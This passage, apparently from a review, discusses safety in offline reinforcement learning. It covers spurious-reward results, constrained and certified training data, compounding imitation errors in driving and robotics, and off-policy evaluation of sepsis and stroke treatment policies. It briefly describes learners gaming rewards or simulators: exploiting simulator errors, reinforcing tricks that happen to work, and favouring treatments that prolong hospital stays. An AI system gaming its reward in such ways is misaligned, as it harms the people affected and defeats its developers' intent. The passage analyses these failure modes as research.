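Negating the reward penalizes hopping, but the learner can still rate leaving the data as worse. If each step has a reward of −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, hopping forever has a value of −100. In the settings that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI, an estimated value can go as low as twice the worst possible total, which here is −200. The learner can therefore rate falling as worse than being penalized forever. They call this tendency a "survival instinct", an incentive to stay within the data over the long term.

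Their theorem assumes that the records cover the best policy, and it adds two conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have what the paper calls a positive bias. To define the bias, take a set of possible false rewards. For each false reward $\tilde r$, let $\Pi(\tilde r)$ be the policies that earn the most of it while staying within the data. Leaving out a small allowance for approximation, the data are positively biased to the extent that

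$$\max_{\tilde r}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r)}\;\bigl[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\bigr]\le\varepsilon$$

holds for a small $\varepsilon$. Here $V$ is the true value of a policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In other words, whichever false reward the learner pursues, it can't do badly without leaving the data.

Under these conditions, the learned policy is close to the best one and rarely leaves the data. The remaining error shrinks as the amount of data and the degree of pessimism grow. Offline learning can therefore succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. Data from a perfect expert always have this bias, because a policy can stay within them only by doing what the expert did. Data can also have this bias if a human operator steps in whenever something is about to go wrong.

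The bias is absent from another D4RL task, in which a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah runs for 1,000 steps whatever it does, so a record's length doesn't indicate its quality. Agents trained on false rewards in this task did no better than imitation in most cases. Results also depended on the algorithm. On medium-skill records of a walking robot, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the false ones. On Meta-World, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat imitation when trained on false rewards.

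The results are less striking than they first look, because Li and colleagues deleted the moments of falling from the hopping data before training on false rewards. Without that deletion, an agent could stay within the data by lying on the ground. When they made the same deletion for the true reward, ATAC's score on the random movements rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so the deletion accounts for much of the apparent benefit of a false reward on that data.

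They also tried up to four settings for each dataset and reward, ran the resulting agents and kept the setting that did best on the real task. A developer who had only the false reward and couldn't run the policy would have to guess how much pessimism to use.

### Broader data and biased data

The bottom row of the hopping table shows a drawback of diverse records. With the true reward, records from many policies produced the best agent, which scored 101.5, compared with 84.8 for the single medium policy's records. But the agent trained on them scored only 48.1 when the reward was negated, compared with 91.5 for the single policy's. Diverse records contain many ways to keep going without falling, only some of which involve hopping forward quickly, and the learner needs a correct reward to tell them apart.

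Li and colleagues note that this goes against the common advice to collect data that are as varied as possible. The safety protection comes from the data being narrow, so a developer who adds records to make a system more capable also widens the range of behavior that a faulty reward could lead it to learn. Text from the whole internet is about as broad as data get, so a language model trained on it could presumably behave in a great many ways, good and bad, while staying within its data.

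Narrow data do not help if they are biased towards bad outcomes. Hospital records could easily have the opposite bias to the hopping robot's data, because patients who recover go home and their records stop, while patients who stay ill keep producing data. A learner that prefers long records would favour treatments that keep people in hospital. The developer could prevent this by marking discharge as a success that lasts forever, which is how Li and colleagues treated completed tasks in Meta-World. Without that change, all the Meta-World runs would have been equally long, and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

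According to the paper, when the bias conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. Its example is racial and gender bias. If past decisions were prejudiced, a pessimistic learner tends to stay close to them, and a developer can't easily correct this by relabelling the same records with a fairer reward.

### Learning under a safety limit

The theorem implies that if the data contain only safe situations, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely enter an unsafe one. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a simulator in which robots carry out tasks while avoiding hazards. They deleted every unsafe moment from the data and trained ATAC on the rest, with no other safety measure. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks. The best specialised method for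 each task, which had access to the unsafe data and their labels, did so on seven. But on two tasks in which a simulated car drives in circles, ATAC's cost was more than five times the limit.

Specialised methods give the learner a second score, called the cost, which counts safety violations, and seek the most reward within a cost budget. The obvious way to do this is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward. If the weight is too small, the policy exceeds the budget, and if it is too large, the policy does almost nothing. Many methods adjust the weight while the policy is still changing. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the two adjustments interfere with each other, so that training swings back and forth or settles on a policy with almost no reward. Setting the weight properly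 also tends to require off-policy evaluation, which is unreliable. Their method chooses the weight from a short list as training proceeds. In their tests, a list of two weights worked well, and using more than five added little.

A budget for average cost can allow rare disasters, since nine runs with no violations and one with a cost of 100 average out at 10. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates from the records whether a violation is still avoidable in each situation. Training pushes the policy towards more reward if a violation is avoidable, and towards the smallest violation if it isn't. In use, the system generates several candidate actions and discards those it estimates to be unsafe. It then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the least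 dangerous candidate if none passes.

On all 26 simulated tasks, including driving in traffic, this method kept the average penalty for unsafe behaviour within the limit. Plain imitation of the same records, which include unsafe behaviour, exceeded the limit on every task but earned more reward. On a scale where 1 is the best run in the data, the method's average reward was 0.47 compared with 0.49 for imitation on one group of tasks, 0.54 compared with 0.72 on another, and 0.35 compared with 0.40 on the driving tasks.

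These are averages over 20 test runs for each of three trained policies, so some runs or policies can exceed the limit even when the average does not. On one task the mean cost was 0.65 of the limit, but the standard deviation across the three policies was 1.10, so at least one policy must have exceeded the limit. Keswani and colleagues write that discarding actions reduces violations but does not eliminate them. They also tested the policies in a simulator, which a hospital may not have.

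### Certifying the data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) offers a guarantee that a developer can check before training a policy. A labeller first compares pairs of short clips and marks which looks safer. A network learns from these comparisons to score situations, and each recorded run gets the average score of its situations. The labeller then judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen runs is within the cost budget. Starting with the best-scoring 15% of runs, the procedure tests statistically whether few enough of the selected runs are over budget, then loosens the threshold step by step until a test fails. It keeps the last selection that passed and trains a policy to imitate it. If the first test fails, the procedure issues no certificate and falls back on a conservative selection.

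Under the main settings, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are over budget. That chance is measured over all attempts, including those that end in a refusal, so where certificates are rare, most of them could be wrong. On a task with a four-legged robot, the procedure issued a certificate in under 1% of repeated draws, and essentially all of those certificates were wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the training data, so it doesn't limit what a policy trained on those data will do.

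The trained policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, but the procedure issued certificates on only four. The table compares the trained policies with imitation of all the data on those four tasks.

| Task | Reward, all data | Reward, certified data | Change in reward | Cost, all data | Cost, certified data | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,596 | 2,124 | −18% | 106 | 3 | 20 |
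| Walker2d | 2,698 | 2,661 | −1% | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| CarGoal1 | 15.6 | 8.5 | −46% | 22.4 | 7.9 | 25 |
| PointGoal1 | 17.5 | 7.2 | −59% | 36.9 | 8.7 | 25 |

The reward lost varies from almost nothing to more than half. On Walker2d and CarGoal1, imitation of all the data was already within budget, so on CarGoal1 a developer would give up nearly half the reward for a wider safety margin. The labels in these experiments came from the simulators' cost functions, and human labellers would introduce errors.

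Imitating mostly or entirely safe runs can still produce an unsafe policy. In a test with a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the runs selected for training were over budget, well below the permitted quarter, yet the imitator's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even an imitator trained only on runs that were actually within budget averaged 37.

How much unsafe data a developer can tolerate also depends on how the learner uses it. Haroon and Fleming gave the certified selections to a second learner, which aims for a target reward instead of imitating everything equally. It stayed within budget in every run on all four tasks, although it had gone well over budget on both CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 when trained on the full data. They then certified eight tasks under a relaxed standard that allowed 40% of the runs to be over budget. The imitator remained safe on 22 of 24 selections, but the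 reward-seeking learner went over budget on at least one selection for every navigation task. An imitator averages over its examples, so a minority of unsafe runs has limited influence. A learner that aims for high reward gives unsafe runs more weight because they often earn more reward.

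## What have robots and self-driving cars shown?

A careful driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain almost no examples of getting back from the edge of the road. A system trained to imitate these recordings has little to guide it if it drifts there. This problem is the main reason to think that giving up exploration could make a system less safe, and roboticists have worked on it since the late 1980s.

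*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a kart around a video game track by predicting a person's steering from the picture on the screen. The program did almost as well on recordings it had not seen as on those it had trained on, so the usual test found no overfitting. But when it drove the kart itself, it failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra recordings fixed this.

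### How small errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the worst-case bound in which an imitator's mistakes grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and, in the situations the demonstrator meets, the imitator picks the wrong action with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step. Write $e_t$ for the probability at step $t$, so that $e_1+\dots+e_T=T\epsilon$. Until its first mistake the imitator meets the same situations as the demonstrator, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that it may be outside the data support, and at worst it gets every remaining step wrong. No run can contain more than $T$ mistakes, so the expected number is at most

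$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,T \;=\; T\cdot T\epsilon \;=\; \epsilon T^2 .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, an imitator whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would average 0.1 mistakes per run, or one every ten runs. The bound allows an average of 100. An imitator would reach that if it went wrong at the first step of one run in ten and never recovered, making 1,000 mistakes in that run and none in the other nine. If the error rate is the same at every step, the worst case is an average of about 48. The kart program steered five times a second, so 1,000 steps would take it a little over three minutes.

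The bound is on the number of wrong actions rather than accidents, and many wrong actions do no harm. But it explains how a system can look almost perfect on recorded data and still fail badly in use.

### Letting the learner drive

The best-known remedy is to have an expert label the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. After each round of driving, the developer adds the expert's labels to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator for the next round. In the early rounds, the expert can take the controls for some steps so that a poor driver doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never meet.

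Suppose the finished policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations it reaches itself, and that one mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Imagine a run in which the policy drives for a while and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the policy errs at that step, so it adds at most $u\epsilon$ to the expected cost. Moving it from the start of the run to the end therefore adds at most $uT\epsilon$. In the example above, this bound is 0.5 if the expert can always recover at a cost of 5. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 100 again.

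In the kart game, the track floats in space and the kart can fall off anywhere. More laps by the human driver didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program practised for one lap per round. After five rounds it almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Ross and colleagues saw the same problem in Super Mario Bros., where the imitator kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from farther back, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when right next to one.

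The kart experiment measured safety in a limited sense, because falling off the track is the game's equivalent of an accident. The Mario experiment measured only how far the character got.

Like exploration, DAgger puts an unfinished policy at the controls, so it can crash. But the policy learns only from the expert's answers and gets no reward for what happens, so DAgger largely avoids reinforcing tricks that happen to work. A developer worried about reward hacking could therefore allow this kind of practice while still forbidding reinforcement learning.

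Human corrections don't fix every failure. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned from a pilot's corrections to fly through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. It would sometimes dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. The drone had no memory of trees it could no longer see, and more corrections would not have changed that.

### When errors stay small, and when they explode

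Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how much error remains after a learner trains on a given number of demonstrations. They studied behavioural cloning with the log loss, which penalises the learner more when it gives the demonstrator's action a lower probability. Developers train language models with the same loss.

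Their main step is to look at whole runs. Suppose the imitator departs from the demonstrator somewhere in 1% of runs. Even if it earns nothing at all in those runs, it loses only about 1% of the total reward, however many steps each run has. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator's shortfall is at most

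$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among. With a million candidates, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss to around 1% of the largest possible reward, with 95% confidence. The number of demonstrations is the same for ten steps as for ten thousand.

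The imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Foster and colleagues also proved that letting the learner act and ask the expert can't improve on this guarantee in general.

The result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly, which Bagnell had earlier called far too strict in general, and that the learner uses the same network at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, or the demonstrator's behaviour varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ when every step earns reward. Foster and colleagues expect that imitation is often unstable in practice and that interaction with an expert helps, for reasons their assumptions leave out.

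One such reason is that most robots' actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, and counting mistakes makes sense only when the learner chooses among a few options, such as buttons. An imitator that steers 3.01 degrees where the driver steered 3 has strictly made a mistake, and it will make one at nearly every step. Its performance depends on whether these tiny differences die away or grow.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially, even on a machine that settles down if left alone. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. In either world, a small disturbance fades if the robot does nothing or follows that world's expert. But each expert's way of acting makes disturbances grow in the other world, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information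 for the learner to work out which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would imitate either expert poorly.

If a policy responds smoothly to its situation and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere, the ratio of its error in use to its error on the demonstrations can grow at least as fast as $1.05^T$ over $T$ steps, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because both worlds have the same reward, so knowing the reward doesn't help to tell them apart.

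Robot developers already use some techniques that avoid this problem. In a simulation of the hard case, plain cloning did badly, while a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better. The diffusion policy improved further when the robot carried out four or eight actions in a row before observing its situation again, presumably because it had fewer chances to react wrongly to its own errors. A robot that sent no commands made larger errors at first but ended up doing better than every learned policy.

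Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations around the expert's path. This fits the finding that offline reinforcement learning can do better with a noisy expert's records than with a perfect one's. Without such data, if the machine tips over when left alone, there are some tasks that no method can learn only by watching. These are worst cases, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, yet its errors did not grow in this way.

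### Practice for self-driving cars

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving car company Waymo tried to teach a car to recover from mistakes without letting an unfinished policy drive during training. Even with about 60 days of continuous expert driving to learn from, a policy trained by plain imitation got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

Their network took in a top-down view of the road, with other vehicles drawn as boxes, so the researchers could edit the recordings. They shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the expert had been heading. Some of these invented paths hit other cars or left the road, and the researchers added penalties for both so the network could learn from collisions without any real crashes.

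The researchers compared five versions of the network in simulation, using 20 variations of each difficult situation. When the car started off-centre on the way into a bend, plain cloning never recovered. All the versions that had trained on edited recordings recovered at least half the time, and two of them recovered every time. When a parked car blocked the way, four versions hit it about half the time. The fifth, which for a random half of its examples learned only from the penalties, hit it 10% of the time. The study measured safety directly, although 20 hand-built variations can't show how often a car would crash on real roads. The final version also drove a real car.

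This is good evidence that a developer can supply recovery data without exploration if someone can work out the right recovery. That is fairly easy for a car that has drifted out of its lane. Bansal and colleagues thought that merging into traffic, where other drivers react, might need a lot of exploration in a simulator.

The study also shows that tests on recordings can mislead a developer who is checking a system before use. On 10,000 recorded examples, plain cloning predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version did, although it was a far worse driver. A developer who could compare the policies only on recordings would have chosen the wrong one. A network can also predict well on recordings for bad reasons. If it sees the car's recent motion, it can learn to brake at stop signs only when the car is already braking. This works on an expert's recordings, but when the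 network drives, it never starts to brake. The researchers dealt with this by hiding the car's past motion in half of the training examples.

Four years later, in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) added reinforcement learning in a simulator. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. They rewarded the car for keeping its distance from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. A separate model estimated how likely each scene was to end in a collision or near miss. The table shows how often the car collided or left the road after training on the most difficult 10% of scenes.

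| Training | Practice in the simulator | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice | Yes | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Yes | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Yes | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

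On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed less than half as often as plain cloning. A version trained with practice, but only to imitate the human driver, achieved about half of that improvement. The rest apparently came from the reward, though the methods also differ in other ways. On the full set of scenes, imitation with practice did slightly better than the combined method, but the difference could be chance.

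Choosing better training data helped at least as much as practice did, and it required no exploration. Plain cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes when trained on all the recordings, but in only 5.79% when trained on the most difficult tenth of them.

The combined method also covered less of the route, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. In a sample of 40 of its failures, seven were collisions after it had strayed into another lane or merged badly, compared with none in a sample of 40 failures of imitation with practice. Its reward did not account for lanes or traffic rules. Another 15 of the combined method's 40 failures happened when vehicles following their recorded paths ran into it. Real drivers might have avoided those collisions, so its true failure rate may be lower than the rate in the table.

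Lu and colleagues measured safety, and all the exploration took place where it could not hurt anyone. Both Waymo studies report results for early systems on scenes chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of the cars now on the road.

### Practice on real robots

Simulators are less useful for robots that handle cloth or liquids. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a policy can score better in a learned simulator than it would in reality by exploiting the simulator's errors. The review recommends that developers report human interventions and safety incidents alongside success rates.

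One way to limit the risk of practising on real hardware is to collect a batch of experience, train on it offline and test the new policy before collecting the next batch. Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025), a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, learns from practice on real robots. The company first trained it with offline reinforcement learning. The robots then attempted each task by themselves, while people stepped in to correct them. Training used labels for how much better or worse actions turned out than expected, so the model could learn to favour the better ones.

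The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Robots that fail less often may well be safer too, for example by spilling less hot water, but these figures measure only task success.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, counted the failures during practice that a person has to put right, such as a broken object or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Before each action, a learned model predicts the next few steps. If the predicted risk is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. Both the model and the recovery policy learn from demonstrations beforehand and stay fixed while the robot practises.

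The researchers tested this on a real robot arm, allowing 50 practice attempts at each of three tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball across uneven turf. Their method had 73.1% fewer failures than an ordinary method that also starts from an offline policy. In simulation, the average reduction was 43.6%, and the robot still failed between 879 and 3,393 attempts per task over a million steps of practice.

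Performance on the real arm also improved by a reported average of 11.3% over the policy each task started with. The same calculation gives about 15% for the ordinary method, so the extra safety may have slowed learning a little, although the scores vary too much to be sure.

To teach the robot what to avoid, people had to steer it into failures by remote control. Together with the demonstrations of success and recovery, this took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Causing failures on purpose is easy to justify when the object treated as fragile won't actually break. It would be harder to justify for a car or a surgical robot, where a developer would presumably have to create the failures in a simulator.

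### When a motor weakens

Even a robot that stays on its intended path can go outside the range of its training data if its body stops responding correctly to the policy's commands. If a worn motor delivers only 70% of the commanded force, the policy has to command 1.43 times as much to produce the same motion, and the training data may contain no such command. Pessimism makes this worse because it discourages the unfamiliar commands that would compensate for the wear.

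In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) tested this on three simulated legged robots. They trained policies offline on expert records, then changed the force at each joint by up to 30%, or 50% for the four-legged ant. An algorithm searched for the most damaging combination of changes. In the table, an expert scores about 100.

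| Robot | Offline only, no fault | Offline only, worst faults | After practice without faults, worst faults | After practice with faults, no fault | After practice with faults, worst faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111 | 14 | 17 | 84 | 84 |
| Half-cheetah | 97 | 12 | 41 | 90 | 55 |
| Ant | 120 | −21 | 33 | 130 | 92 |

Practice helped most when it included the faults. After a million steps of practice with healthy motors, the hopper was almost as fragile as before. After practising with faults, it coped well with them but scored about a quarter lower with healthy motors. Random faults did much less damage than the worst ones, and the offline policies still scored between 63 and 87 under them.

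The scores measure reward for walking forward, not safety, though a real robot that loses control of its legs could hurt someone. Ayabe and colleagues point out that an offline policy could still learn to compensate if the records already contained the right commands. As with noisy demonstrations, another policy or a person would first have to find them by trial and error.

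## What has medicine shown?

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to medical treatment work mostly from hospital records. Robot developers can train an unfinished policy in a simulator or on objects that don't matter, but doctors have neither option with a critically ill patient. The researchers therefore have to judge a new policy before anyone has tried it.

Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They disagree about how much of each to give, so the records contain many different treatments for similar patients, and a learner can compare the results. Learning from these records puts no patient at risk, but a hospital then faces the difficult decision of whether to use a policy that no doctor has followed.

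### Judging a policy nobody has followed

The most direct form of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, relies on the records of patients whose doctors happened to choose what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's outcome gets the weight

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the patient's condition at decision $t$ and $a_t$ is the treatment the doctor gave. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. The weighted average of the outcomes is the estimate for the new policy. If the policy recommends a single treatment each time, one disagreement with the doctor reduces a patient's weight to zero.

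The effective sample size measures how much evidence the average rests on:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

If ten patients have equal weights and everyone else has zero, the effective sample size is 10. If one of the ten has nine times the weight of each of the others, it falls to 3.6, because that patient's outcome counts for half of the weighted average.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions in a row, and doctors agree with each one half the time. A patient's whole treatment matches the policy with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, so about 1 patient in 1,024 can inform the estimate. A hospital with 10,000 records would have about ten such patients. If doctors agreed with each decision 90% of the time, about 3,500 patients would match, and at 99% about 9,000 would.

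Real studies can come out as badly as the first of these cases. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to set the dose of a sedative every six hours in intensive care. Their records covered 2,531 admissions, with an average of about 17 decisions each, but the effective sample size was 3.33. Importance sampling put the new policy's return at −0.475, compared with 0.283 for the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the new policy ran from −3.197 to 1.222, so it could have been much better or much worse than the doctors.

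The researchers also used fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a value for each situation and action, assuming that the new policy makes all the later decisions. It estimated a return of 0.390 for the new policy and −0.051 for the doctors, which reverses the ranking. This method can use every record, but it has to extrapolate when the policy recommends a dose that doctors rarely gave. Its estimates also varied widely for the doctors' own policy, even though the records contain that policy's results. Across five test sets, they ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while those from importance sampling ranged from 0.270 to 0.292.

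Both methods favoured the new policy on 274 admissions from a second database, where the effective sample size was 8. Lee, Chung and colleagues concluded that the policy might help doctors but needed further off-policy evaluation. But reanalysing the same admissions won't add patients whose treatment matched the policy.

A developer can use medical records to check a policy only to the extent that the policy resembles what doctors already do. A policy that departs further from current practice could improve on it more, but its safety is harder to establish in advance.

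### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind, developed at Imperial College London, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), which describes a later experiment with the system, reports that the system learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston. It divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient to one of 750 states in each block. It then worked out which doses in each state gave the best expected chance of surviving for 90 days.

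The developers estimated that more patients would survive under the AI Clinician's policy than under their doctors' decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended. It tended to recommend less fluid than the doctors gave, and earlier or higher doses of vasopressors. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, said the team planned to trial the system in UK hospitals.

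Earlier that year, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had described weaknesses in both kinds of evidence. Its co-authors included three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal. The group trained a similar policy on the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, so the effective sample size could be no larger than that. Those 25 had also stayed in intensive care for only about 15 hours, compared with an average of 52. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

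One of the estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and they were at lower risk to begin with.

The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, but also for one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most of the doses the policies could recommend were tiny compared with the largest in the records, so a big gap between the recommended and actual doses usually meant the patient was very ill.

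Learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the learner had hardly any data on what happens without treatment, it rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. Pessimism is designed to prevent this error. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the sorting of patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

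Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the AI Clinician itself and examined its suggestions for individual patients. This check is useful because a policy with a good average score can still recommend something dangerous for a particular person. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included some of the system's original developers, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the AI Clinician against them in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Such an assessment doesn't depend on an estimate of survival, but it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

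The developers then took the system into hospitals in stages. In the first study, XP1, it ran in "shadow mode", meaning that the doctors on duty would not see its output, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. Off-duty intensive care doctors looked at batches of patient data instead. Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a plan for a second study that would run the system in real time at the bedside in four UK intensive care units. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), gives a target of 64 participants and a completion date of June 2023, but it was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still call the absence of randomised trials a major barrier to using systems like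 this one.

A bedside test also measures how doctors respond to the advice, which records can't show. A doctor may follow a recommendation, ignore it or settle on something in between, so patients receive a mixture of the AI's policy and the doctors' own. Even a perfect evaluation of the AI's policy would therefore not predict what happens when doctors use it as advice. So far, researchers have studied doctors' responses mainly with preset cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares how often critical care physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI.

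### Vasopressin and confounding

Septic shock is a severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors treat it with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and sometimes add a second, vasopressin. No randomised trial has established when to add it. Another sepsis study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for this decision from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The researchers tested the rule, known as OVISS after the study, on another 628 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

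In the outside hospitals, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Patients would also have started the drug earlier and while on lower doses of norepinephrine. Those whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Importance sampling favoured the rule overall, but the result was inconclusive for the 628 California patients.

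The odds ratio would measure the rule's benefit if patients whose care matched the rule were otherwise like the rest. But the records omit some likely confounders (factors that affect both the treatment and the outcome), including where the infection was and how quickly doctors controlled its source, for example by draining an abscess.

A confounder of this kind could produce a similar odds ratio even if the drug did nothing. Suppose doctors control the infection quickly in 1,000 patients, of whom 20% die, and slowly in another 1,000, of whom 40% die, and that giving vasopressin early changes neither rate. If the first group's doctors are also more attentive in other ways, they might give the drug early to 60% of their patients, compared with 40% in the second group. Then 28% of the patients who got the drug early die, compared with 32% of those who didn't, which gives an odds ratio of 0.83.

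Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for the confounders they had recorded and calculated how strong an unrecorded one would have to be to explain the remaining association. This measure, called an E-value, was 1.46, which means that a factor that raised both the chance of matching the rule and the risk of death by about 46% would be enough. A factor like the speed of infection control could plausibly have effects that large.

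The result also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks of time instead of one-hour blocks, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. When they gave later rewards slightly less weight, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its interval included 1, the value that indicates no effect.

The reward subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 when the dose of norepinephrine fell. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that these small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for a death. Twenty reductions would cancel the penalty, leaving aside the discount on later rewards, and the study followed patients for up to 120 hours. Murray, Bauer and colleagues also note that the combined evidence from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggests a smaller benefit,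 with a relative risk of death of 0.95 and an interval that includes no effect. But those trials didn't test this rule, and timing may matter.

Confounding can also enter through the reward, as Rhee (2026) found in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The study used records from 44,894 patients in a Korean registry. The reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Under one version of this reward, fitted Q-evaluation rated the learned policy 0.0101 higher than the doctors' policy (p = 0.0002). The approximate E-value was 18.37, so an unrecorded confounder seemed very unlikely to explain the result.

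Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition on admission and changed the reward to count only the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction may remove up to 27% of a real benefit, but that is too little to explain the drop. The E-value had not revealed the problem because it concerns factors missing from the records, whereas severity was in the records and distorted the reward.

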